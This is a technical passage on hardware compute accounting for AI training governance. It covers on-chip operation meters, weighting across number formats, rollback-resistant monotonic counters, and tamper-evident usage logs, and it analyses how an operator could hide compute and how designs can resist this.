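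The size of the register matters too. A 64-bit register holds numbers up to 2^64, or about 1.84 × 10^19, so at the example chip's peak speed a count of single operations would fill it in

(1.84 × 10^19) ÷ 10^15 ≈ 18,400 seconds

The register would fill in about five hours at peak speed, or 13 hours at 40% utilisation, and then go back to zero. A verifier who read it once a week could not tell how often that had happened. Counting in larger units fixes this. A small auxiliary counter can collect single operations and add one to the main register for every million. The main register then lasts about 585 years at peak speed. If the power fails, the count omits at most the last unfinished million operations, which is a billionth of a second's work at peak speed.

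### Operations, cycles, chip-hours and energy

A meter could record something other than operations. The table compares the main candidates.

| Unit | Accuracy as a measure of training compute | How an operator could lower the count | What the count reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations, by number format | High, if the meter covers every arithmetic circuit | Use circuits that the meter misses or formats with a low weight | The number formats in use and the amount of work in each |
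| Tensor-core cycles | Good within one chip model, after conversion | Use formats or shortcuts that do more per cycle | How busy the tensor cores were |
| Chip-hours | A ceiling only | Get more work out of each hour | When the chip was on or rented out |
| Energy | Rough | Run the chip at a lower clock speed and voltage | The general level of activity |

The number of operations in a tensor-core cycle varies, so a verifier who counts cycles needs a conversion factor for each chip model and number format. A Hopper tensor core performs 1,024 operations per cycle in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. An Ampere tensor core performs half as many as Hopper in 16-bit. The verifier also needs to define an active cycle carefully. According to another thread on Nvidia's forum, recent chips have two similar counters, one for the unit that issues matrix instructions and one for the tensor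 cores themselves. The two counts are usually close, but the first can be higher because the issuing unit also handles some other instructions.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The example run takes 69 million chip-hours. From that figure alone, a verifier can conclude only that the chips performed no more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations, the total at peak 16-bit speed. If the chips could run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling doubles to 5 × 10^26. Even on the 16-bit assumption, a developer using chip-hours to prove that it stayed below 10^26 operations would have to stop after 28 million chip-hours, or 23 days. Chip-hours are therefore a poor measure for customers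 near a threshold, though they work well for those far below it.

Energy is easy to measure. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes a running total of the energy used by chips in its MI200 and MI300 series, in millionths of a joule. Data centres also have electricity meters outside the chip, which an inspector can check without trusting the chipmaker. If each chip in the example cluster draws 700 watts, the run uses about 49 gigawatt-hours, and each joule corresponds to roughly 570 billion operations. But the number of operations per joule changes with the number format, the clock speed and the time the chip spends waiting for data. Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives an error rate for detecting training this way.

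Counts of operations in each number format are the best basis for a numerical limit, because measurements in other units have to be converted into operations before they can be compared with the limit. Energy and chip-hours are more useful as checks on those counts. An operator who tampered with the operation meters would also have to explain why its chips drew enough electricity for 50% more work than the meters recorded.

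### A weighted total across number formats

Computers store numbers in different widths. A 16-bit number takes half the space of a 32-bit one and is less precise, and an 8-bit number is less precise again. A rule that sets one limit for all of them needs to decide how much each operation counts:

W = Σ (w_f × N_f)

Here N_f is the number of operations in format f, w_f is the weight of that format, and W is the sum over all formats. The simplest choice is to set every weight to 1. Another is to make the weights proportional to bit width, with 1 for 16-bit, 0.5 for 8-bit and 0.25 for 4-bit operations. US export rules similarly rate a chip by multiplying its peak speed by the bit length of the operation.

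Suppose the example cluster performs 2 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and 8 × 10^25 in 8-bit. With equal weights the total is 10^26. With weights proportional to width it is

(1 × 2 × 10^25) + (0.5 × 8 × 10^25) = 6 × 10^25

The same run is at the limit under one rule and well below it under the other.

Developers use low precision because it is faster and reduces model quality only slightly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, and reported that in its tests the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. If an 8-bit operation improves a model nearly as much as a 16-bit one, a weight of 0.5 undercounts it, and a developer who switches to 8-bit can do twice the training under the same cap. Equal weights avoid this loophole. They may be too strict for 4-bit arithmetic if it reduces quality more, but for a safety limit, being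 too strict is better than being too lenient.

Giving any number format a weight of zero would be a serious mistake. The EU's AI Act counts floating-point operations of any width but not integer operations, while the revoked American order counted both. An operator can imitate floating-point arithmetic with integers, so a meter that ignored integers could miss a large share of a run. The operator gains nothing from this if every format has a reasonable weight. Building one 16-bit product from 8-bit parts by the ordinary method takes four 8-bit products, which together count for twice as much as the original even at a weight of 0.5.

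The right weights will probably change as training methods do, so the chip should store a separate total for each format, and the rule should set the weights. The chip should also keep a total for operations that fit no listed format, so that a later firmware update can't enable operations that go uncounted. Separate totals reveal something about a developer's training recipe, which may be a trade secret. The root of trust could keep these totals inside the chip, apply the agreed weights and sign only W.

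### Sparsity and recomputation

Nvidia's tensor cores can skip some multiplications by zero. If a developer arranges a matrix so that two of every four neighbouring values are zero, the tensor core processes only the other two and finishes in half the time. A multiplication that would normally take 10^12 operations then takes 5 × 10^11. The meter could record the work performed, which gives the developer credit for the efficiency gain, or the full-size equivalent, which counts a sparse run as much as a dense one. The count of performed work is easier to defend because it has a physical meaning, but the instruction decoder must signal to the meter whether each instruction was sparse. Otherwise two chips doing the same work could report totals that differ by a factor of two. Zeros that the chip does not skip still count, because the tensor core multiplies them.

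Recomputation has the opposite effect and makes the meter's total higher than the developer's. Training passes each piece of text forward through the model to get a prediction, then backward to work out how to correct the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again later. The usual estimate for a language model is

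6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a short piece of text. The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations per parameter and token, and the backward pass for four. If the developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the chip performs eight.

The metered run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would then be 9 × 10^25 by the developer's formula, and both figures would be correct. A rule that sets a limit of 10^26 without specifying which count applies would lead to this dispute in the first close case. The meter can't distinguish recomputed multiplications from new ones, because both use the same instruction. The simplest solution is to define the limit in operations performed and set it high enough to allow for recomputation. If the rule instead lets developers subtract recomputed work, it can cap the deduction at a quarter of the metered total, since one extra forward pass accounts for at most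 two of every eight operations. Work that the cluster repeats after a crash raises the same question on a smaller scale.

### Adapted counters, guarantee processors and security blocks

Besides the enclosed monitoring processor and the scattered security blocks, Ansari's taxonomy includes a cheaper design that adapts the existing performance counters. The RAND study suggests adding logic that compares their readings with a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined operator, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were not designed to resist tampering.

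James Petrie and colleagues proposed the enclosed processor, which they call a guarantee processor, as part of a design called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee). They intend it to monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip, and to track operations without counting any twice. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early ones "may need to compromise on security" and that strong physical protection could take several years. Monitoring the traffic is not enough by itself to count operations, because a short program can order a chip to repeat one multiplication a billion times. The guarantee processor would also need either a meter inside the AI chip or a reliable way to calculate from the program how many operations the chip will perform.

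Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how the security blocks work. Each block controls a piece of essential logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, and makes that logic depend on a usage allowance:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the logic does not work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, usually through the chip's owner.
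3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits, and adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and the logic stops when it reaches zero.

Petrie designed this as an off-switch, but it also works as a rough meter. The authority knows how many licences it has issued, and therefore the most that each chip can have done. The operator gains nothing by cutting the power, because the chip loses its unused allowance and keeps no record that could be restored to an earlier state. Each restart adds at most that chip's unused allowance to the overestimate. Converting this upper limit into FLOP is harder, because a block that controls a data switch counts routed data rather than arithmetic.

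The design's main strength is that an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic beside them, whereas cutting one wire would disable a single central meter. The attacker could instead look for a path through the chip that no block controls, so Petrie proposes auditing the layout and putting several blocks on every path. With 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block, the example cluster would need a billion licences a day, or about 11,600 a second, which a few servers could sign.

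Die area is not an obstacle. Petrie estimates that a compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and rounds this to 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks on a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors, the share is

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 0.005, or 0.5%

This is a share of transistors, which Petrie treats as a share of area. The two can differ because designers pack memory more tightly than logic, and the figure leaves out the wiring that carries licences to the blocks. Even twice the area would be 1% of the chip. Plain meters would be much smaller. By a rough estimate, a 64-bit counter and its adder take 3,500 transistors, so five counters at each of the H100's 528 tensor cores would take up about 0.01% of the chip.

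Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies and guarantee processors for international verification, but omits a useful option between the two, which is O'Gara and colleagues' combination of secure meters and a small cryptographic module. It would need only counters that software can't reset and a protected connection to the chip's existing root of trust. It would stop an operator from erasing a fifth of a run from the count with one command, though it would not defeat a state laboratory. It also avoids a political problem with Petrie's blocks, which is that a government might agree to have its computation counted but refuse to let anyone else switch off its chips. None of these designs is ready to use. Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites another survey that found no working prototypes.

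### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold processors with a usage meter in the silicon for billing, though these were general server processors. Its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips contained accelerators for tasks such as compression and moving data. With Intel On Demand, customers could pay once to activate a feature on these chips, or pay for use through companies such as HPE and Lenovo.

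For pay-per-use customers, the chip produced a record called a meter certificate. According to Intel (2022), it contained the processor's identification number, a running total of its powered-up time, and a counter for each paid feature. Software could request a signed fingerprint of the memory that held the certificate, which would expose any alteration. The Linux kernel documentation (2022) lists the certificate as a file that software can read but not write. This is close to what compute accounting needs: a count kept in hardware, no write access for software, and a signature.

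The important difference is that Intel's meter counted time, by default in one-second steps. Its 32-bit counters could therefore run for 136 years, while a 64-bit count of an AI chip's operations fills up in a few hours. The meter could show how long a customer had used an accelerator but not how much work the accelerator had done. Intel also had to deter only customers who might underpay a bill, a much weaker threat than a state trying to hide a training run.

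On Demand seems to have ended for commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's public code repository in November 2025 and removed most of the related documents from its website. Intel made no announcement, but HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* says the feature is missing from the newer Xeon 6 processors. Customers had complained about paying extra to unlock circuits in chips they already owned. A meter that leaves every feature working would not provoke that complaint, but Petrie's security blocks might, because they would stop a chip from running until an outside authority approved its use.

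## Monotonic counters that keep the count through power loss

A secure meter keeps its running total in fast memory that loses its contents when the power fails. If the chip then started again from zero, an operator could erase the record of a month of training by switching off the rack. The chip therefore has to save the total in non-volatile memory and detect if an operator replaces it with an older one. A monotonic counter makes both possible, because its value survives a shutdown and can only go up.

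### How rollback defeats a signed record

Signatures alone don't prevent rollback, because an older record also has a valid signature. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a bank account held in SGX, the trusted execution environment on Intel processors. SGX encrypts and authenticates the data it saves, but the machine's owner controls the disk. The owner starts with a balance of 300 and spends it all, paying 100 to one person and 200 to another. The owner then restarts the program with a copy of the file saved before the payments. The file passes every check, the balance is 300 again, and the owner pays 100 to a third person.

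An operator could hide four weeks of training from a meter by copying the chip's saved total beforehand and restoring the copy afterwards. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes the same weakness in usage licences, explaining that a signature on the list of used licences stops simple edits but doesn't stop someone from restoring an old list, and that standard flash memory is usually easy to write from outside.

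The remedy is to give each record a version number. Intel's *Monotonic Counters* describes a scheme in which a program raises the counter at every update and writes the new value into the data. If the counter is at 57 and the saved record contains 41, the record is old. Only the counter needs special memory, so the totals can stay in ordinary flash.

A counter does not reveal whether a second copy of the program is running. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 proposed systems based on SGX and found roughly 20% vulnerable to such cloning, including some whose counters protect them from rollback. Compute accounting would have this weakness if the meter were a program on the host processor, because the operator could run one copy for the verifier and another for the hidden work. A meter built into the AI chip's circuits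 would avoid this weakness because it has no second copy.

### Saving the total at intervals

In the simplest design, the chip copies its running total to flash at regular intervals. O'Gara and colleagues give once an hour as an example. After a power cut, the chip resumes from the last copy, so the count omits any work done between that copy and the power cut.

The example chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, or 1.44 × 10^18 at 40% utilisation. To report the run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP as 10^26, the operator has to hide 4 × 10^20 operations on each of its 50,000 chips, which is about 278 hours of work. Shortly before the meter's hourly save, the operator stores the half-trained model on disk, cuts the power and restarts, which erases almost an hour of work from the meter's count without losing the training progress. One cut every six hours would be enough. If each restart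 took ten minutes, the 69-day run would last about two days longer.

Shorter intervals make this impractical, but they require more writes.

| Save interval | Writes in five years | Most operations lost per power cut | Power cuts per chip needed to hide a sixth of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 43,800 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 278, or one every six hours |
| One minute | 2.6 million | 6 × 10^16 | 16,700, or one every six minutes |
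| One second | 158 million | 10^15 | 1 million, or one every six seconds |

Flash wears out because each erasure damages it slightly. Makers commonly rate each page of flash in a small controller for 10,000 to 100,000 erasures. Counters in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found on many servers' main boards, last somewhat longer. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) gives them a life of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. Over an AI chip's service life, saving the count hourly would stay well below those limits, but saving it every second would exceed even the upper one more than a hundredfold.

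A designer can avoid most of this wear by having the chip write each new record after the last one and erase a page only when it is full. If each record takes 16 bytes, for the total and a checksum, a 4-kilobyte page holds 256 records between erasures. Five years of hourly saves then need only 171 erasures, while saves every second need about 616,000. Spreading those 616,000 over 62 pages, or about 250 kilobytes of flash, keeps each page under 10,000 erasures. O'Gara and colleagues are right that frequent saves can wear out flash, but a modest amount of extra memory solves the problem at one save a second.

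However often the chip saves its count, a power loss can erase the count of operations performed since the last save. With one save per second, the chip could perform 10^15 operations between saves, so the design still has to handle the unsaved count.

### Saving at power-off with a capacitor

A capacitor can supply enough energy to save the count once as power fails. In this design from O'Gara and colleagues, a circuit detects the power failure and immediately copies the total to flash. The stored value is then exact, and an occasional write at shutdown causes hardly any wear.

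The energy needed is small because the capacitor has to run only the memory and its controller, not the whole AI chip. If the write takes 10 milliseconds at 0.1 watts, it uses 1 millijoule. A capacitor of 1,000 microfarads that falls from 3.3 to 2.7 volts releases

½ × 0.001 × (3.3² − 2.7²) = 0.0018 joules

or 1.8 millijoules, which is nearly twice as much as the write needs.

A capacitor makes an honest operator's count more accurate, but it can't protect the count from a dishonest operator, who can remove it with a soldering iron. The operator can also time a power cut to interrupt the write, which might leave a number that is half old and half new. The chip can guard against a damaged record by keeping two copies and never overwriting the newer valid one. But after an interrupted write it falls back on the older copy, so any compute done since that copy was saved goes uncounted.

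### Rounding up at every start

After each power cut, the chip can remove the operator's gain by adding a full interval to the saved total, which is the most work it could have done since the last save. The interval should be measured in operations rather than time, so that the operator can't stretch it by interfering with a clock.

The order of the steps matters. If the chip added the interval only in fast memory, the operator could cut the power again before the next save and use the same interval repeatedly. A safer method is to store a ceiling, C, and raise it before doing the work:

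1. At start-up, the chip reads C from non-volatile memory and sets its running total to C.
2. It writes a new ceiling, C + I, where I is the interval, and confirms that the write succeeded.
3. It enables the arithmetic circuits.
4. Before the running total reaches the new ceiling, the chip raises the ceiling by another I. If that write fails, the arithmetic circuits stop at the ceiling.

The true total cannot exceed the stored value, no matter when the power fails. Suppose I is 10^17 operations, or 100 seconds at peak speed. Five years of continuous work at that speed would need only 1.6 million writes. With the 16-byte records described above, a single page would be erased about 6,200 times.

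This protection can overcount an honest operator's compute by up to I per restart. If a chip loses power ten times during the 10^26 run, its total is too high by at most 10^18, or 0.05% of the 2 × 10^21 operations it performed. If I were an hour of work at peak speed, the error could reach 1.8%. During an orderly shutdown, the chip can avoid the overcount by saving the exact total and marking it as final. At the next start, it must replace that record with a new ceiling before any work begins.

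Step 4 stops the chip if the operator blocks writes to the memory. Outside parties cannot use this rule to shut the chip down, since the chip needs only its own memory to continue. A government that rejects a remote off-switch could still accept this rule.

TPMs already round up in this way. *NV Indexes*, by Arthur, Challener and Goldman, describes "hybrid" counters that the TPM keeps in fast memory and saves after a set number of increments. After an unclean shutdown, the TPM sets the counter to the highest value it could have reached without another save. The constants published by iPXE, an open-source project for starting computers over a network, allow up to 255 increments between saves. If the TPM saves a counter at every multiple of 256 and the power fails at 600, the last saved value is 512 and the counter restarts at 767.

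TPMs also count their resets and restarts. Under *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), a standard from the industry's Trusted Computing Group, signed reports include these counts, so a verifier can compare two reports to see how many resets and restarts occurred in between. A similar count in an AI chip would expose an operator who cut the power four times a day, although repairs and crashes would account for some restarts.

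### Burning fuses one at a time

O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting by burning fuses in sequence, one per step, because a burned fuse can't change back. The number of burned fuses is the stored value, so restoring an old copy can't return the counter to an earlier value. Ordinary binary numbers don't work because going from 0111 to 1000 would mean restoring three burned bits.

One fuse a day for five years takes 1,825 fuses. Petrie rounds this to 2,000 for daily licences. For accounting, it makes more sense to burn a fuse after a fixed amount of work, such as a day's operations at peak speed:

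10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19

The example chip would burn 23 fuses during the 10^26 run. Each fuse represents about 4% of the chip's share, so fuses alone give a coarse count. Rounding up by a whole fuse after every power cut would make the count less accurate, since ten restarts could add 43%.

Fuses work better as a lower bound for a more precise counter. The chip keeps the detailed total in flash, and at each start it checks that this total is at least as high as the burned fuses imply. An operator who restores an old flash record can then hide at most one fuse's worth of operations before the check fails. The operator could still hide more work by repeating this before the chip burns each new fuse, so the flash needs its own protection against rollback.

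Burning fuses also requires a higher voltage than the chip's logic uses. Petrie proposes a voltage generator that several security blocks share, but warns that an attacker might disable an external voltage source. The chip should therefore confirm each burn before it continues, as it does with the ceiling in flash.

### Memory limits at advanced processes

Rewritable memory on the same die as the AI processor would be ideal, because the operator could not unplug it or eavesdrop on the connection, but it is not currently available on the manufacturing processes used for leading AI chips. A flash cell stores charge behind an insulating layer and needs roughly ten volts or more to write. Transistors made on an advanced logic process run at about one volt, and the voltage needed to write flash would destroy them. Foundries have largely stopped offering flash on logic processes more advanced than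 28 nanometres, and the H100 uses a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

Magnetic memory is the most likely substitute, as it needs less voltage. TSMC and the chipmaker NXP announced a 16-nanometre version for cars in 2023. The same year, Samsung said it planned to reach 8 nanometres in 2026 and 5 nanometres in 2027, also for cars. An AI chip designer could not rely on those plans for a product on a 3-nanometre process. Fuses do work on advanced processes, so the remaining options are one-time fuses on the die and rewritable memory on a separate chip.

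A separate memory chip can be cheap, since it can use an older process, but the connection to it needs protection. *CRISP* (2024) notes that the eMMC standard for storage chips has included a Replay Protected Memory Block, with a secure monotonic counter, since version 4.4. Phones use this kind of memory to prevent their owners from restoring old security data. The AI chip and the memory would share a secret key and work as follows:

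1. To save a total, the AI chip sends it with the memory's current write count and an authentication code that only a holder of the key can compute.
2. The memory checks the code and the write count, stores the total and raises the write count by one.
3. The memory returns an authenticated confirmation.
4. To read the total after a restart, the AI chip sends a fresh random number. The memory returns the number and the total under a new authentication code.

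If an operator records these messages and replays an old write, it fails because the write count has changed. Replaying an old answer to a read fails because it contains the wrong random number, and swapping in another memory chip fails because that chip doesn't have the key. The operator can still block messages, so the AI chip must receive the confirmation before it does more work. The remaining attack is to open the memory chip and extract its key or alter its cells, so any protective enclosure should cover the memory as well as the AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting flash in a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, since disturbances in the supply can cause exploitable errors.

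### Intel's withdrawn SGX counters

SGX shows what can go wrong with counters outside the processor. Its processor die held no rewritable state, so Intel used protected storage managed by a security engine in a companion chip, as Cen and Zhang explain in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*. The two parts authenticated each other and set up an encrypted session every time the service started.

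Many programs shared SGX's protected storage. SGX kept their counters in an ordinary database, arranged as a tree in which each branch contained a hash of the entries below it. It stored only the top hash in protected storage, and any change to an entry changed that hash. An AI chip could protect separate totals for each number format in the same way, with one small write to protected storage per update.

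Matetic and colleagues found that the counters were slow, taking 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment, and that their memory became unusable after 1.05 million writes. An increment every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in about three days, one a minute in two years, and one an hour in 120 years. The memory would therefore last long enough for an hourly compute total, though its limited endurance was a serious problem for a busy financial service.

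Deletion was the more serious weakness for accounting. Matetic and colleagues found that removing the battery from the main board, or reinstalling Intel's platform software, deleted every counter. Cen and Zhang advise programmers to detect a lost counter and handle the error. An AI chip should refuse to sign new totals after such a loss, because restarting at zero would let the operator hide past compute use. TPMs avoid the problem by starting each new counter at the highest value that any counter on that TPM has ever reached, so deleting and recreating a counter can't lower the count.

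Intel later withdrew the service from Linux, which most AI servers run. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* explains that support ended with version 2.9 of its software kit and that some cloud companies use a TPM instead. Intel also states that server hardware lacks the component that provided the counters. An accounting scheme for AI servers therefore can't use SGX's counters. A rule that depends on a manufacturer's counter service should require the manufacturer to maintain it.

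### Keeping counts on other machines

Matetic and colleagues built ROTE because they thought a single machine could not prevent rollback efficiently. In ROTE, a group of machines store one another's counter values. When a program changes its state, its machine sends the new counter value to the others and waits for their replies before accepting the change. After a restart, the machine retrieves the latest value from the group and compares it with the value in the saved file.

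The group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines, where f is the number that an attacker controls and u is the number that may be out of reach. An update reaches at least n − u machines, and so does a later query. These two sets have at least n − 2u = f + 1 machines in common, so at least one honest machine in both has the latest value. A group that must tolerate two compromised machines and three unreachable ones needs nine members. Updates took only one to two milliseconds on a fast local network and did not wear out any flash.

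ROTE's weak point is a reset of the whole group to its initial state. An attacker might struggle to do this in the setting ROTE was designed for, but under compute accounting the operator owns every chip in the data centre and can switch them all off together. A verifier that already held signed totals would notice the reset but would not know how much work the chips had done since the last report. Preventing this would require some group members that the operator does not control and that can supply the latest values by themselves. A verifier willing to run such machines could just as well store the totals directly.

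Petrie's 2024 design normally records used licences in secure memory on the chip. For chips without such memory, Petrie suggests requesting a signed allowance of operations from the regulator at every start, much as the security blocks do. The political objection to remote off-switches then applies here too. A larger allowance reduces how often the chip must contact the verifier but adds more to the overcount at each restart.

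### What firmware can supply

Some of the hardware may already exist. According to Nvidia's description, quoted in Petrie's 2024 study, the H100 NVL (the plug-in card version of the H100) has a separate security device that prevents the card from starting with old firmware. That device needs protected memory to record the oldest permitted version, and this record is a simple monotonic counter. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, but Nvidia's public documents don't show how much space is free. If 100 spare bits had to cover five years at peak speed, each would represent 1.6 × 10^21 operations, or about 80% of the example chip's share of the 10^26 run. That is enough to record a few large licences but not to enforce a limit on training.

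| Part of the design | Where it can come from | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for raising the ceiling, rounding up and stopping | Firmware | Firmware can stop the arithmetic circuits, and the operator can't reset the meter |
| Very coarse count in spare fuses | Firmware | The chip has free fuses and can burn them after sale |
| Approval from the verifier at each start | Firmware | The operator accepts outside control over start-up |
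| About 2,000 fuses with a protected voltage source | New silicon | The designer reserves them before manufacture |
| Direct connection from the meter to the root of trust | New silicon | The designer includes a secure meter |
| Rewritable memory with an authenticated link | Board or package change | The memory has a shared key and physical protection |
| Capacitor for a final save | Board change | The chip still rounds up if the save fails |

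Firmware might also store the count in the TPM already on the server's main board. A TPM can restrict who writes to its memory, so the GPU could hold the secret needed to write there and use the host computer only to carry messages. But eight GPUs often share one server, and technicians move them during repairs. Each move would separate a GPU from its stored total, and the operator could claim that a suspicious loss was routine maintenance. A TPM is a reasonable stopgap for domestic rules, where an inspector can ask about the repair, but a weak basis for a treaty.

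For new chips, the best design is a small rewritable memory beside the AI chip, connected by an authenticated link, with fuses on the die that set a minimum for the count. The manufacturer can give the memory its key during assembly, and the AI chip can derive its own copy from the secret already in its fuses. The memory is then tied to that chip for life and moves with it during repairs. The extra parts are small, but they have to be on the board or in the package before the chip reaches an operator who may want to falsify the total.

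## Tamper-evident usage logs

A usage log shows when a chip performed its operations, how it divided them between jobs, and how many signed reports the operator has obtained and kept to itself. A protected total shows only how many operations the chip has performed, such as 2.4 × 10^21. The links between the log's records expose changes even if the operator keeps the whole log on its own disks.

### Building the chain

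The chip writes a record at regular intervals, such as once an hour. It also writes one after any event that might matter to a verifier, such as a restart, a firmware update, a tamper alarm or the signing of a report. The procedure has five steps:

1. The root of trust reads the running total from the secure meter.
2. It adds a sequence number, the hash of the current firmware and the hash of the previous record.
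3. It hashes the complete record.
4. It keeps the new hash for use in the next record, and sends the record itself to ordinary storage.
5. When a verifier asks for a report, the chip signs the latest hash together with the verifier's fresh random number.

In symbols, the hash of record n is

h_n = H(n, C_n, F_n, h_(n−1))

where H is the hash function, C_n the running total and F_n the firmware hash. One signature on the latest hash covers the whole log, because that hash depends on every earlier record.

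The table shows the first four hours of the example chip at 40% utilisation. It shortens each hash to four characters.

| Record | Running total (10^18 operations) | Firmware | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | Version 7 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 2.88 | Version 7 | 3fa1 | b82c |
| 3 | 4.32 | Version 7 | b82c | 09de |
| 4 | 5.76 | Version 7 | 09de | e417 |

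Suppose a treaty takes effect at the end of the second hour, and the operator wants to make the third hour's work appear to have happened before then. It raises the total in record 2 from 2.88 to 4.32. The second hour now appears to contain 2.88 × 10^18 operations, which is plausible because the chip can perform 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. But the altered record has a new hash, say 55f0, while record 3 still contains b82c. If the operator updates record 3, that record's own hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in record 4. If it updates record 4 too, the final hash no longer matches e417, which the chip has signed.

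Deleting record 3 also breaks the chain. The sequence numbers jump from 2 to 4, and record 4 contains 09de instead of the hash of record 2. The operator can't repair either fault without changing the final hash.

### Cutting off the newest records

Deleting record 4 leaves no such trace. Records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain, and the operator may have a genuine signature on 09de from an hour earlier. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. The verifier can detect the deletion if it already holds the later hash, e417. Otherwise the chip has to count its records in a monotonic counter and sign the count on request. If the count is four and the operator produces three records, one is missing.

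If a chip also protects its total operation count, truncating the log alone can't hide any operations, because the shortened log would end at 4.32 × 10^18 while the meter read 5.76 × 10^18. But truncation could hide a restart, a firmware change or a tamper alarm, none of which affects the total, so the separate record count is worth having.

Ma and Tsudik also consider writing records at a fixed rate, so that the verifier knows how many to expect. They object that most computers log events, which occur at irregular times. Hourly meter readings avoid this objection, but a chip writes nothing while its power is off. The verifier couldn't tell an hour without power from a deleted record using the fixed rate alone, but could with a stored count.

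### Keys that the chip replaces and erases

An operator who extracts the device key could write a false history from record 1 and sign it, unless the verifier already held hashes from the real one. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed in 1998 a way to protect the records written before a break-in. Each record carries an authentication code made with a secret key, A_j, and the machine replaces the key after every record:

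A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

The machine then erases the old key. Because H works in only one direction, an intruder who finds the current key can't calculate the earlier ones. A trusted computer that received the first key, A_0, can calculate every key and check every code.

If the operator breaks into a chip after 1,000 hourly records, about six weeks into the 69-day run, it can't forge replacements for those records, but it can delete them or write false ones from then on. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it, and that it can't protect records written after the break-in. They expect a log to contain entries that an intruder would want to remove, such as a warning of attempted tampering. An AI chip's sensors must therefore trigger such a record, and the chip must replace the key, before the intruder reaches the key. An intruder who avoids the sensors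 leaves no warning, and could later add records of a fake attack to mislead investigators about when the break-in happened.

Ma and Tsudik found that a verifier who tests only the code on the final record can miss forgeries. An intruder with the current key can alter older records, recalculate the chain and put a valid code on the final record, so the log passes that test. Testing the code on every record exposes the change, and an ordinary computer can test five years of hourly records in under a second.

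Their own scheme combines all the codes into one signature from which nobody can remove a part. This stops an intruder who breaks in later from truncating the log. In compute accounting, however, the operator has access from the first day. If the combined signature leaves the chip every hour, the operator can save each version and later present an old one with a shortened log. The scheme therefore doesn't replace the stored count.

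Shared keys raise another problem for treaties, because a verifier that holds the key A_0 can create valid codes as well as check them. A rival state acting as verifier could forge a record and accuse the operator of a violation. A treaty would therefore need a public-key design, which Ma and Tsudik also offer.

### Hash trees

To check record 3 against the latest hash in a chain, a verifier needs every later record. A hash tree, like the one that protected SGX's counters, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four records, following the arrangement in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the calculation is

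h_12 = H(h_1, h_2), h_34 = H(h_3, h_4), top hash = H(h_12, h_34)

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator shows record 3, h_4 and h_12. The verifier hashes record 3, combines the result with h_4 to get h_34, and combines that with h_12. If the final hash matches the signed top hash, record 3 is in the log. The operator does not have to show records 1, 2 or 4.

Each time a tree-structured log doubles in size, the proof for one record grows by only one hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a tree for 80 million events in which a proof for one event took about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The example cluster would write a similar number of records, about 83 million hourly records during its 69-day run. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the cluster would produce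 14 records a second.

A single chip's log is small enough to send whole, so the tree's main benefit there is privacy. But a verifier who has record 3 and h_4 could try every plausible total for record 4 until one produced h_4. If the meter counts in millions of operations, an hour has at most 3.6 trillion possible values, which a GPU could test in minutes. The chip can prevent this by including a secret random number in each record.

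Crosby and Wallach assume the operator keeping the log is dishonest from the start, which fits compute accounting better than Schneier and Kelsey's assumption of an honest machine that an intruder later takes over. A dishonest operator might keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors. Auditors can expose this by comparing the top hashes they received and demanding proof that the newer tree contains everything in the older one. A national regulator and a treaty body would therefore need to exchange hashes, but not the records themselves. If the operator knows nobody will check a particular hash, it can tamper with the records that hash covers.

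The tree can also store totals. Crosby and Wallach attach a value to each record and combine the values at every junction by a fixed rule, such as taking the maximum. If the rule is addition, an operator could disclose the total for 50,000 chips and let the verifier examine a random sample of branches. The same technique lets the operator delete old records under an agreed policy and prove that it deleted no others.

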